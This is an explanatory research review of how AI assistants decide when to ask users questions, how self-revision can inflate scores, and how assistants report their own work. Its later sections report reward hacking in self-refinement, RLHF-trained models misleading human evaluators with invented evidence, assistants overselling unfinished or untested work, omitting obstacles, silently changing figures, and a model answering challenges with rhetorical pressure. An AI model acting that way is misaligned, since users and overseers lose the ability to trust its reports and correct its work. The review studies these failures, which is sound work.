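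More reasoning can help when there is something to look up. At higher reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, opened the second record over 90% of the time, up from under 10%, and acted in fewer than 5% of the ambiguous cases. So although greater effort made GPT-5.4 mini ask fewer questions, it doesn't always make a model more willing to guess.

One well-chosen question can also prevent serious mistakes. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop's customer service system. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the search require the user's street and return an account only if the street matched. As long as users knew their street and gave it truthfully, the assistants completed about as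 many tasks as they had without the second customer.

Making an action reversible reduces the need to ask first, but the assistant must still tell the user about any doubt while she can undo the action. Zhao and colleagues' standard allows an assistant to act first on that condition. They tested 13 earlier models with a tool for reversing the models' own changes. Models that had previously held back now acted more often. Twelve models acted when the search counted a second record, but 11 of them told the user about that record in no more than half of those cases. A user who hears only that her flight is cancelled has no reason to check whose reservation it was while it can still be restored.

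## When to ask during a long task, and how to share one person's attention

The best time for an assistant to ask about a missing detail during a long task depends on how much of the work relies on it and whether the assistant could find it without the user. If the user is running several assistants at once, the best time also depends on what the other assistants need from her.

### How a question's value changes as the work proceeds

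*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helps at different stages of a task. The study used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a detail, and models that could not ask for it. In some runs, a message supplied the detail partway through, for example by naming the file format the user wanted. The message's timing is given as a percentage of the number of actions the model needed when it had full instructions. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts, for short tasks with online tools and for repairs to real code.

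| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | In the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to deliver, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Where the data are, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| What to deliver, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Where the data are, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the tool tasks, an answer about what to deliver helped a lot at the start but hardly at all by the middle. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet data in CSV format, but the models chose JSON. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to switch, and 90% of the way through, all three had finished in the wrong format. A model that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database, so it loses less by waiting to ask.

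According to the paper's abstract, an answer that arrives after the midpoint is worse than no answer. The results show this for only a few combinations, and on code repair even a very late answer helped. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 pairings of a task with a model, so small differences mean little. Some of the code repairs took only one action, so all the messages arrived at the same point, which may have made timing look less important than it is.

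Coding assistants often have little to undo early on because they read before they write. In nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026), Claude Sonnet began editing about 35% of the way through its work and GPT-5 about 50%. A good time to ask is therefore after the assistant has read the relevant files but before its first edit. There is weaker evidence that late requirements cause more rework in real coding sessions. A study summarised in Daniel Vaughan's *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) put the ratio of late to early rework at 1.19, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.64. An analysis the researchers added afterwards gave 1.48.

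Models left to choose when to ask tend to ask late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks, a way to ask questions and a warning that details might be missing. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions.

Having a separate agent watch for missing information may help. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this with a second agent writing the code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of coding tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. Daniel Vaughan's summary of this work, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives 54.8% for an agent that could not ask and 70.4% for one with full instructions. The single agent asked 44% of its questions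 late in the task, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages. Asking earlier may explain part of the improvement, but the pair may also have noticed gaps that the single agent missed.

More questions did not help in that test. By Vaughan's figures, a pair of agents using Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the tasks but asked about 7.6 questions per task, compared with 2.1 for Claude. More questions did help in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), where agents wrote database queries from requests with several gaps. Accuracy rose from 64.9% when agents had to ask two questions to 88.9% when they had to ask ten, although each extra question added less than the one before. Agents that could choose when to stop asking often did so while gaps remained.

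### Whether to search first or ask first

A question at the start may be unnecessary, because the answer could be in a file the assistant hasn't opened. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice of when to ask. In one of its examples, which is close to the shop owner's problem, an agent building a daily sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day.

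The model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, or wait. It can also send the person a question, which stays *pending* until she answers it or the agent withdraws it. She is available in each period with probability a, and answers at most one question at a time. There are four separate costs:

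- delay (w), for each period in which the task is unfinished
- search (c), for each search
- notification (κ, the Greek letter kappa), for each question the agent sends, even if it later withdraws it
- answering (η, the Greek letter eta), for each answer the person gives

Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

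q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records. Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Out of 1,000 such tasks, the records contain the answer in 600, and the first search finds it in 300, a success rate of 0.30. That leaves 700 tasks, and the records contain the answer in 300 of them. The second search finds it in 150 of the 700, a rate of 0.21, and the third finds it in 75 of the remaining 550, a rate of 0.14.

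Wang and colleagues work through a case that uses these chances and gives the agent no other work to do. Each period of delay costs 1, answering costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time and takes two periods to answer on average, so getting her answer costs 2 in delay plus 1 for answering, or 3 in total. Once the agent has sent its question, another search while she is away is worthwhile if 3 × q(k) is more than 0.1. This value is 0.13 for the fifth search and 0.07 for the sixth, so the agent stops after five failures.

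If the agent finds the answer before it sends a question, it also spares the user a notification. How long it should search before asking therefore depends on how disruptive a notification is.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Ask now if a notification costs no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 23.0 |
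| 5 | 0.02 | 46.1 |

If a notification has a cost of 1, asking at once has an expected total cost of 3.48, compared with 3.66 for searching once before asking. If the notification has a cost of 3, searching first has the lower expected total cost, at 5.06 compared with 5.48. Asking at once might bring an answer in the first period, and the agent can keep searching if it doesn't. This advantage is worth about 0.48, while searching first has a 30% chance of making the notification unnecessary.

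### Working while a question is pending

Wang and colleagues prove that having other useful work can make it better for an agent to ask sooner, even though the agent could keep busy with that work while it searches. The table shows the expected costs, calculated from their model, for a case in which a single search shows for certain whether the records contain the answer. The chance that they do is 50%, and a notification costs 1. The other values are the same as before.

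| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, and no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent does better to search if it has no other work, because asking would leave it idle until the person answered. If it has a unit of other work, it can ask and finish that work while she answers, whereas searching would delay it. The shop owner's assistant could ask about time zones and lay out the report in the meantime.

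The last row shows why it matters that the agent can withdraw a question. If the agent has to stop searching once it has asked, asking first gives a total of 4.00, and it should search first instead. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question when it finds the answer, asking first gives the lowest total, 3.55. The agent then always sends a question, instead of half the time, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total still falls because the task finishes sooner.

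These effects also appeared outside the simple set-up. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues tried. The option to withdraw lowered the total cost in all of the settings, and in 19% to 40% of them it also raised the number of answers. So a low number of questions is weak evidence that an assistant is using someone's attention well.

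### Several agents and one person

When one person oversees several agents, answering one agent's question makes the others wait. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated separately for each task ranks the questions in the best order in every case, even if it accounts for how urgent the question is and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself.

Their proof uses an example that could come from the shop. Suppose the owner is always available and two assistants have questions. One is about a rent payment, where delay costs 4 per period and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. The other is about a stock order, where delay costs 1 and the chance is 10%. Answering the rent question first gives a slightly lower total cost, 6.10 compared with 6.14.

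Suppose the owner also has a staff rota to settle, with a delay penalty of 0.5 and an answer only she knows. It is now better for her to answer the stock question before the rent question, at 7.36 compared with 7.65, because the rent assistant will probably find its own answer while she deals with the stock order, leaving her free for the rota. A third task rarely reverses the order of the other two, though. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, it changed which of the other two the best plan answered first in only 0.8%.

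An exact solution for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose the *Pairwise Coordination Policy* (PCP). It works out the lowest expected cost of each task with a person of its own, then of each pair of tasks sharing one person. The difference is the price of sharing:

price for a pair = cost when they share a person − cost of the first alone − cost of the second alone

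For example, suppose two tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, only the person can answer their questions, and she is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. PCP estimates the total penalty for a set of tasks by adding each task's separate penalty to the added penalties for all the pairs. In each period it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate penalty and estimated remaining penalty.

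PCP gives the best possible result when at most two requirements are still missing. When searching can no longer help, its result is at most twice as bad as the optimum. The researchers compared PCP with the optimum and with simpler rules in 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | PCP's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
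| Plan each task as if it had its own person | 1.2% | 21% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% | 18% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

Planning each task separately already comes within about 1% of the optimum, so most of the 18% to 31% saving over the common rules comes from properly weighing search against asking for each task. Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations, PCP's saving over separate planning rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

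Wang and colleagues also tried the policies with real language-model agents running gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit the manager had not stated. A search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts and outdated versions, and a script played the manager. Each row of the table shows the average total cost of a set of four tasks, averaged over ten sets.

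| Manager available | Cost of a search | PCP | Separate planning | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

PCP clearly beat separate planning only when the manager was rarely free and searching had a high cost. A search that cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success was not worth it for any one agent, so under separate planning no agent searched. PCP also counted the benefit to the other agents of leaving the manager free. Its agents searched 3.6 times per set and asked three questions instead of four, which saved 11.2% on average. The saving varied widely depending on when the manager was free, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

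A real system would have to estimate the chances that PCP uses. With moderately wrong estimates, PCP's average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but the gap reached 10% in individual cases. The model also assumes that a person's availability in one period reveals nothing about the next. In practice, people often answer several questions in a row, so agents have a reason to have their questions ready when the person arrives.

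### Guesses and unreliable answers

The agents in this model never act on a guess, and every answer they receive is correct. The supplier test could not check either assumption, because the policies controlled when agents asked and the script always gave the true limit.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that real assistants guess even on live systems. Often they don't notice they are guessing. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, describes agents that overlook a gap in the request and carry on without contacting the user, so they never choose between searching and asking.

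A deliberate guess can be sensible if the work is easy to redo. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a rule for when an agent waiting for another agent's output should guess. In its example, a right guess gains 5 cents and a wrong one loses 1.65 cents. After two wrong guesses, the estimated chance of being right falls from 73% to 55%, but the expected gain is still 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 1.65, or about 2 cents, so the agent guesses again. The loss would be larger if a person had to find the mistake.

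An assistant can ask a question and build a provisional version while it waits for the answer. As with other work it could do in the meantime, this is a reason to ask early. The shop owner's assistant could ask about time zones and meanwhile prepare the report in local time, with the zone as an easily changed setting. But it should not treat her silence as agreement. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes simulated users who let an agent's wrong assumption stand unless the agent asks them to confirm it.

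If the user will be away during a task, they can settle the most important choices beforehand. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system that asks before writing code when the user is present, but in an unattended run builds first and leaves the decisions until the user returns. Its designers considered having unattended runs stop early to ask, but decided against it, arguing that people can foresee the decisions that would invalidate a lot of work.

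Users' answers can also be wrong, particularly about facts. *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents with simulated users. Some of these users confidently propose the wrong cause of a problem, at rates based on real sessions.

An agent can still make mistakes after the user answers its question correctly. *AppWorld-UL* describes agents that broke one of the original requirements while applying a correct answer. Others asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies, which is a risk of saving questions to ask together. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents' first attempts at implementing requirements that added new information partway through a task succeeded 77.3% of the time, but 11.4% of the requirements they had already met failed a later check.

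An agent should search longer before asking if the person's answers are unreliable. Suppose that in the earlier example only 60% of her answers settle the matter, and that she has to answer the same question again when one doesn't. The expected cost of getting a usable answer from her rises from 3 to 5, so an agent with a pending question should stop searching after six failures instead of five. This assumes that the agent can tell when an answer hasn't worked.

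Records can mislead an assistant in the same way. December's report may have "all times local" in its header even though the owner has since changed her mind. If the assistant relies on that header, it can cite it beside the January totals, so she can see why it used local time without having to answer a question first.

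## When a revised answer looks better and is not

Self-revision can make an answer more convincing without making it more correct. The model may then give its own poor draft a high score, or the user may overlook errors she would have caught in the first version. Each failure needs its own evidence, because a draft that the model overrates won't necessarily mislead a person.

Suppose the shop owner's assistant corrects the total in its sales report and tidies the layout, but leaves the days in UTC. The report now has fewer errors. But the wrong total might have led her to check the other figures more closely, and the revised report has no obvious error to make her do that.

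### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) first showed that a model can mislead its own judge through *reward hacking*, which means raising a score that stands in for a goal without getting closer to the goal. Researchers usually study reward hacking in training, but in this experiment the scores rose within a conversation, while the model stayed the same.

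Pan and colleagues had the same model act as both judge and author. As judge, it scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay using that feedback. Each series began with one of 23 essays by real applicants and ran for five revisions. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series per model. Three people then scored each essay by the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

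GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five revisions, GPT-3.5's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 could grade these essays roughly as people did, but not after taking part in the revisions.

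One of the paper's sample essays is about a school choral-speaking team whose members skipped practice. The first revision mostly reworded phrases, changing "I felt a shadow enveloping me" to "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", and the judge raised the essay's score for detail from 5 to 8. Two rounds later the author returned the essay word for word, and the judge lowered the same score from 9 to 7, so some of the change in such scores is noise.

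The gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones was clear when author and judge were given the same history, and it was wider when they shared three rounds instead of one. When they were given different amounts, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model reading the same text misinterpret the rubric in the same way. But each combination had only 23 series, so the study could have missed a real gap, and the role of shared history is less certain than the score inflation itself.

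GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and human scores for its later drafts rose. With GPT-3.5, human and model scores both improved steadily only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. People largely agree on what counts as a grammatical error, which leaves less room for a judge to mistake a change for an improvement.

### Newer evidence on self-assessment

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters on current models. Newer studies test parts of it and suggest that the conversation still affects the judge. Khullar and colleagues, who showed this for code, also found leniency across ten leading models toward other kinds of work, such as actions the models had taken on a computer. This leniency mostly affects work the model has just produced, so a developer who tests a judge on other models' outputs will underestimate it.

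A model can become more lenient even after repairing a different piece of work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models look for errors in solutions to mathematics problems. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. In those runs, the rate at which the models reported errors in correct solutions was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The models had mostly become less willing to report an error, with no detectable improvement in telling right solutions from wrong ones.

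Reporting fewer errors did little harm in the experiment, because most of the errors the models had been reporting in correct solutions were imaginary. The models also missed slightly more real errors, by 0.3 to 1.6 points, than they did with no earlier exchange. Still, a falling number of reported problems is weak evidence that a draft is improving, since the judge may only have become more lenient. The effect also depends on the model, and was reversed in one of two models that the researchers had excluded because they barely responded to instructions to be strict or lenient.

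Seeing the history can also lower a judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving a supposed previous score, picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the models gave lower grades with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its grades by an average of 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the note did not remove the effect, though the researchers tried this on only one task and model. An assistant that can still see its first low score may go on revising a draft that is already good enough. Showing the judge only the current draft, as in a fresh-context review, avoids both problems.

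Models also differ in how they rate their own work. *RefusalBench* (2025) compared how often each model passed its own outputs with how often other models passed them. The table shows the difference in percentage points on two datasets.

| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | +15.6 | +43.0 |
| GPT-4o | +8.1 | +20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +1.5 | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −8.7 | −26.3 |

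GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro passed all their own outputs in the first set, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own outputs more harshly than other models judged them. The other models' verdicts can also be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error.

A model can overrate its own answer without being biased towards its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that much apparent self-preference arises because models can't judge hard cases, whoever wrote the answer. Allowing for this removed almost all of the measured self-preference on one mathematics test, although some models, notably the Qwen2.5 family, still favoured their own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, the study of medical images, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the model's answer was wrong than when it was right. A self-check of that kind approves nearly every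 answer, including the wrong ones.

If an assistant revises its work until its own score passes a threshold, the result depends on how strictly it scores. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines research agents that revise this way, up to three times at each stage. When the agents reviewed one another's papers, OpenAI's Codex gave every agent its lowest scores and Kimi Code gave every agent its highest, so the same paper could pass one agent's threshold and fail another's. These differences in strictness were larger than any tendency of the agents to favour their own papers.

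A strict self-review can also look more productive than it is. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers flagged more of the wrong ones than any other reviewer, but accuracy did not improve significantly. They also rejected 35% of the right answers. It took 6.6 rejections to get one useful repair, compared with 2.3 when the reviewer came from a different model family. Most of the wrongly rejected answers stayed right only because the model repeated them despite the criticism.

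The gap between score and quality can become extreme when a system keeps optimising for a judge's approval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with vocabulary the judge favoured, which raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to produce answers that it would itself approve. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When they rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points without inflating the judge's approval. Both cases involve far more optimisation than a round or two of revision, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in an ordinary session.

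### Training that made errors harder for people to find

The best-known evidence that optimisation can mislead human readers comes from training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They compared small models before and after RLHF on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. For the training, they used automatic scores meant to imitate human ratings.

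People then judged whether each answer was correct. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and could run the program on their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, scoring model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
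| QuALITY, general scoring model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers on each task. The models were hardly more accurate after training.

The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on questions from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the questions, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' simple tests. In one case, evaluators approved a program that passed all of their own tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake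 easier to find.

There is serious doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the QuALITY passages so short that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model did not see the passage, so it could reward an answer for being persuasive but could not check whether it was correct.

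Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general scoring model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the scores no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The problem also didn't return when they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not rerun the human evaluations or the other two training set-ups. A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that developers often have to shorten texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check long sources either.

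The human results still show that people can find one set of wrong answers much harder to reject than another, even with equal effort. The critique casts doubt on how often normal training produces wrong answers that are this hard to reject.

Wen and colleagues trained a model over many updates with a score that rewarded apparent correctness. An assistant revising a report during a session gets no such score from the user, and its model does not change, so the increases of 24 and 18 points can't serve as estimates for revised drafts. The study does support the more limited inference that a revision can make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right, by making an argument more consistent, adding supporting detail or getting a program through its simplest tests. Wen and colleagues did not test self-revision, so finding out whether it has this effect often enough to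 matter would take another experiment.

### How people review polished work

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people find fewer errors in text or code after a model has revised its own draft. The closest is *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, an undated study by the software company Atlassian, which gave 903 office workers a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

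Some participants read rough notes, and others read a version that AI had polished without removing the flaws. Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second, even though they spent 62% more time on the review. They were also less willing to criticize it. Marking the polished version "Early Draft" and asking for feedback almost eliminated the difference. Managers and people over 45 noticed the flaws about equally well in either version.

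This is good evidence that presentation alone can affect what people notice, because the flaws stayed the same. But the test used only one document, and Atlassian does not give the detection rates. An assistant's first draft, unlike rough notes, is also usually tidy already, so revising it may add little polish.

Records of real use are consistent with the same effect but don't establish it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have trusted the work because it looked finished, but Anthropic notes that they may also have tested it elsewhere or had tasks where factual precision mattered less. Software developers in *3100 Opinions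 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) find clean-looking AI code harder to review, and think it passes faster because reviewers pay less attention. These are opinions, however, and the Atlassian readers took longer over polished work.

An answer can also become more persuasive after a user objects to it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged the model's analysis, it added appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, as concluding that this compromises the whole arrangement of having a person check the model's work, but that conclusion is too broad for this evidence. Stephen Downes points out that the model was GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts that the consultants' task had a correct answer. If it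 didn't, the model wasn't necessarily defending a mistake.

### Telling repair from concealment

Users may also find fewer errors after a revision because the revision removed them, as self-revision often did on logic problems. So a drop in complaints could mean that the answers improved, that the remaining errors became harder to spot, or both.

In a made-up example of 100 sales reports, readers find 100 errors in the first drafts and 40 after revision, whichever explanation is true.

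| Version | Errors present | Errors found | Share found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| Revised, with repair only | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| Revised, with concealment only | 200 | 40 | 20% | 160 |
| Revised, with some of each | 120 | 40 | 33% | 80 |

To tell whether a revised answer is better or only looks better, someone has to count the actual errors before and after revision and compare those counts with the number of errors readers find. The count can be based on a known answer, a full set of tests or the judgment of an expert with plenty of time, but not on the judgment of the model that made the revision, because that is also in doubt.

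The last row shows that a revision can make errors harder to find and still leave the user better off, because she misses 80 errors instead of 100. Let d₀ be the detection probability before revision and d₁ the lower one afterwards. The number of missed errors falls only if the revision reduces the total number of errors by a share greater than

(d₀ − d₁)/(1 − d₁)

If the share of errors that readers detect drops from 50% to 20%, the revision has to remove more than 37.5% of the errors to leave fewer unnoticed. If polish instead lowers detection by 22%, as it did for the first flaw in the Atlassian study, detection drops from 50% to 39%, and the revision has to remove more than 18%. Self-revision often removes that many on problems with checkable answers, but it may well not on a document whose flaws are in the plan.

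A fall in the share of errors that readers find doesn't prove concealment either, because revision tends to remove the obvious errors first. Suppose that half of the 200 errors are obvious, such as wrong totals, and readers find 80 of those 100. The other half are subtle, such as days in the wrong time zone, and readers find only 20. If revision fixes 80 obvious errors and no subtle ones, readers will find 16 of the remaining 20 obvious errors and 20 of the 100 subtle ones. The share found drops from 50% to 30%, although every remaining error is as visible as it was before.

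Researchers could test whether revision makes errors harder to see by tracking individual errors. They would list the errors in a set of first drafts, have an assistant revise the drafts without outside help, and mark each error as fixed or still present. They would then randomly assign readers to see either the first drafts or the revisions, without telling them which version they had. If readers find the surviving errors less often in the revisions than in the first drafts, revision has made those errors harder to see. Researchers would count any new errors separately, since these have no counterpart in the first drafts.

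If readers catch fewer errors in a revised report, their false alarms can help show why. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, measured both by planting errors in the system's grades. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct grades. If readers of a revised report flagged fewer wrong figures and also fewer right ones, they would probably have become more trusting, as the models did after an earlier repair. A plain "Early Draft" label might be enough to correct that. If they flagged fewer wrong figures but as many right ones as before, the errors would have become harder to recognise, and readers would need an outside check to find them.

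## What assistants tell users about their errors and corrections

What an assistant tells a user about its work affects how closely she checks it. A made-up example shows how much a false claim can matter. Suppose one report in five has a wrong total, and comparing the totals with the deposits would catch nine in ten of these errors. The owner notices half of the errors if the assistant doesn't claim to have checked the totals, but only a tenth if she believes it did. The table gives the results for 1,000 reports.

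| What the assistant does | Wrong totals delivered | Owner notices | Owner misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no check and claims none | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Makes the check and reports it | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Reports a check it never made | 200 | 20 | 180 |

If the assistant always says it checked but does so only nine times in ten, she misses about 34 wrong totals, far fewer than with no checks. But 18 of those 34 are in the 100 reports where the assistant falsely said it had checked.

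### False claims, omitted obstacles and silent repairs

The note about the bank deposits is a false claim of success. Anyone with the session's record can check such a claim by looking for the action that would make it true.

An obstacle is harder to find when the assistant doesn't mention it. If the records for 29 January fail to load and the assistant adds up the other 30 days without saying so, the owner will assume that the total covers the whole month. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, found omissions difficult to spot because a reviewer has to go through the entire session.

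When an assistant fixes a problem without telling the user, the output can be correct and still hide an assumption. For example, an assistant might count three payments with no shop listed as New York sales because they came from a card reader used there. The totals are correct, so checking them against a known answer wouldn't reveal the assumption. But the owner doesn't know about the rule, so she can't object to it when she moves that reader to Los Angeles in February.

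Correcting an error silently also causes trouble when the user has already seen the earlier version. One of the conversation failures listed in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) is an assistant contradicting its earlier statements without acknowledging the change. If the owner has copied $78,850 into her accounts and then receives a report with $79,850 and no explanation, she has to work out which figure is right.

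### How often developers complain about false reports

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in coding sessions where developers pushed back on the assistant, and in 22.58% of them (about 3,600) the assistant had reported inaccurately on its own work. Typically, it presented partial or untested work as finished. For example, it might say that a feature worked, and the developer would reply that it still failed. In 28% of the episodes with inaccurate reports, the assistant had also broken an explicit instruction, sometimes while claiming to have followed it.

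Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes involving false reports grew, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. Command-line work also made up more of the sessions in the later months. False reports made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line work, compared with 20.36% in code editors, so this shift alone would raise the overall share. Within each setting, the increase was not statistically significant.

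Multiplying these shares by the overall rate of episodes gives roughly 1.4 complaints about false reports per 100 user messages on the command line and 2.7 in code editors. So users complained about false reports less often on the command line, even though such reports made up a larger share of the complaints there.

None of these figures measures how often assistants' reports are false. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false, and the developer notices and objects to ten of them. If she also makes 34 complaints about other things, false reports account for ten of her 44 complaints, or 23%, although only 5% of the reports were false. If 200 reports had been false and she had still noticed only ten, the study's figure would still be 23%.

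### Comparing claims with the record

Transluce avoided this problem by checking what assistants claimed against what they had done, whether or not the user objected. It used coding sessions from its own staff and from the public collection *SWE-chat*. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the assistant's messages alone would give a user too favourable an impression of the work, when the assistant had the information to give an accurate one. Transluce calls this *overselling*.

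| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 1.8% covers only severe cases, in which the overselling was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or had serious consequences, as when the assistant concealed that untested code had gone into live use. One milder case involved a claim that the user could check at a glance. The assistant had added a link to a web page and listed the link as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the assistant had never seen it.

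The figure for all overselling is less certain than the one for severe cases. Transluce used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against each verdict of severe overselling before accepting it, but didn't do this for milder cases. The judge also counted a misleading claim even if the assistant corrected it a few messages later. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, so the results mostly describe a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

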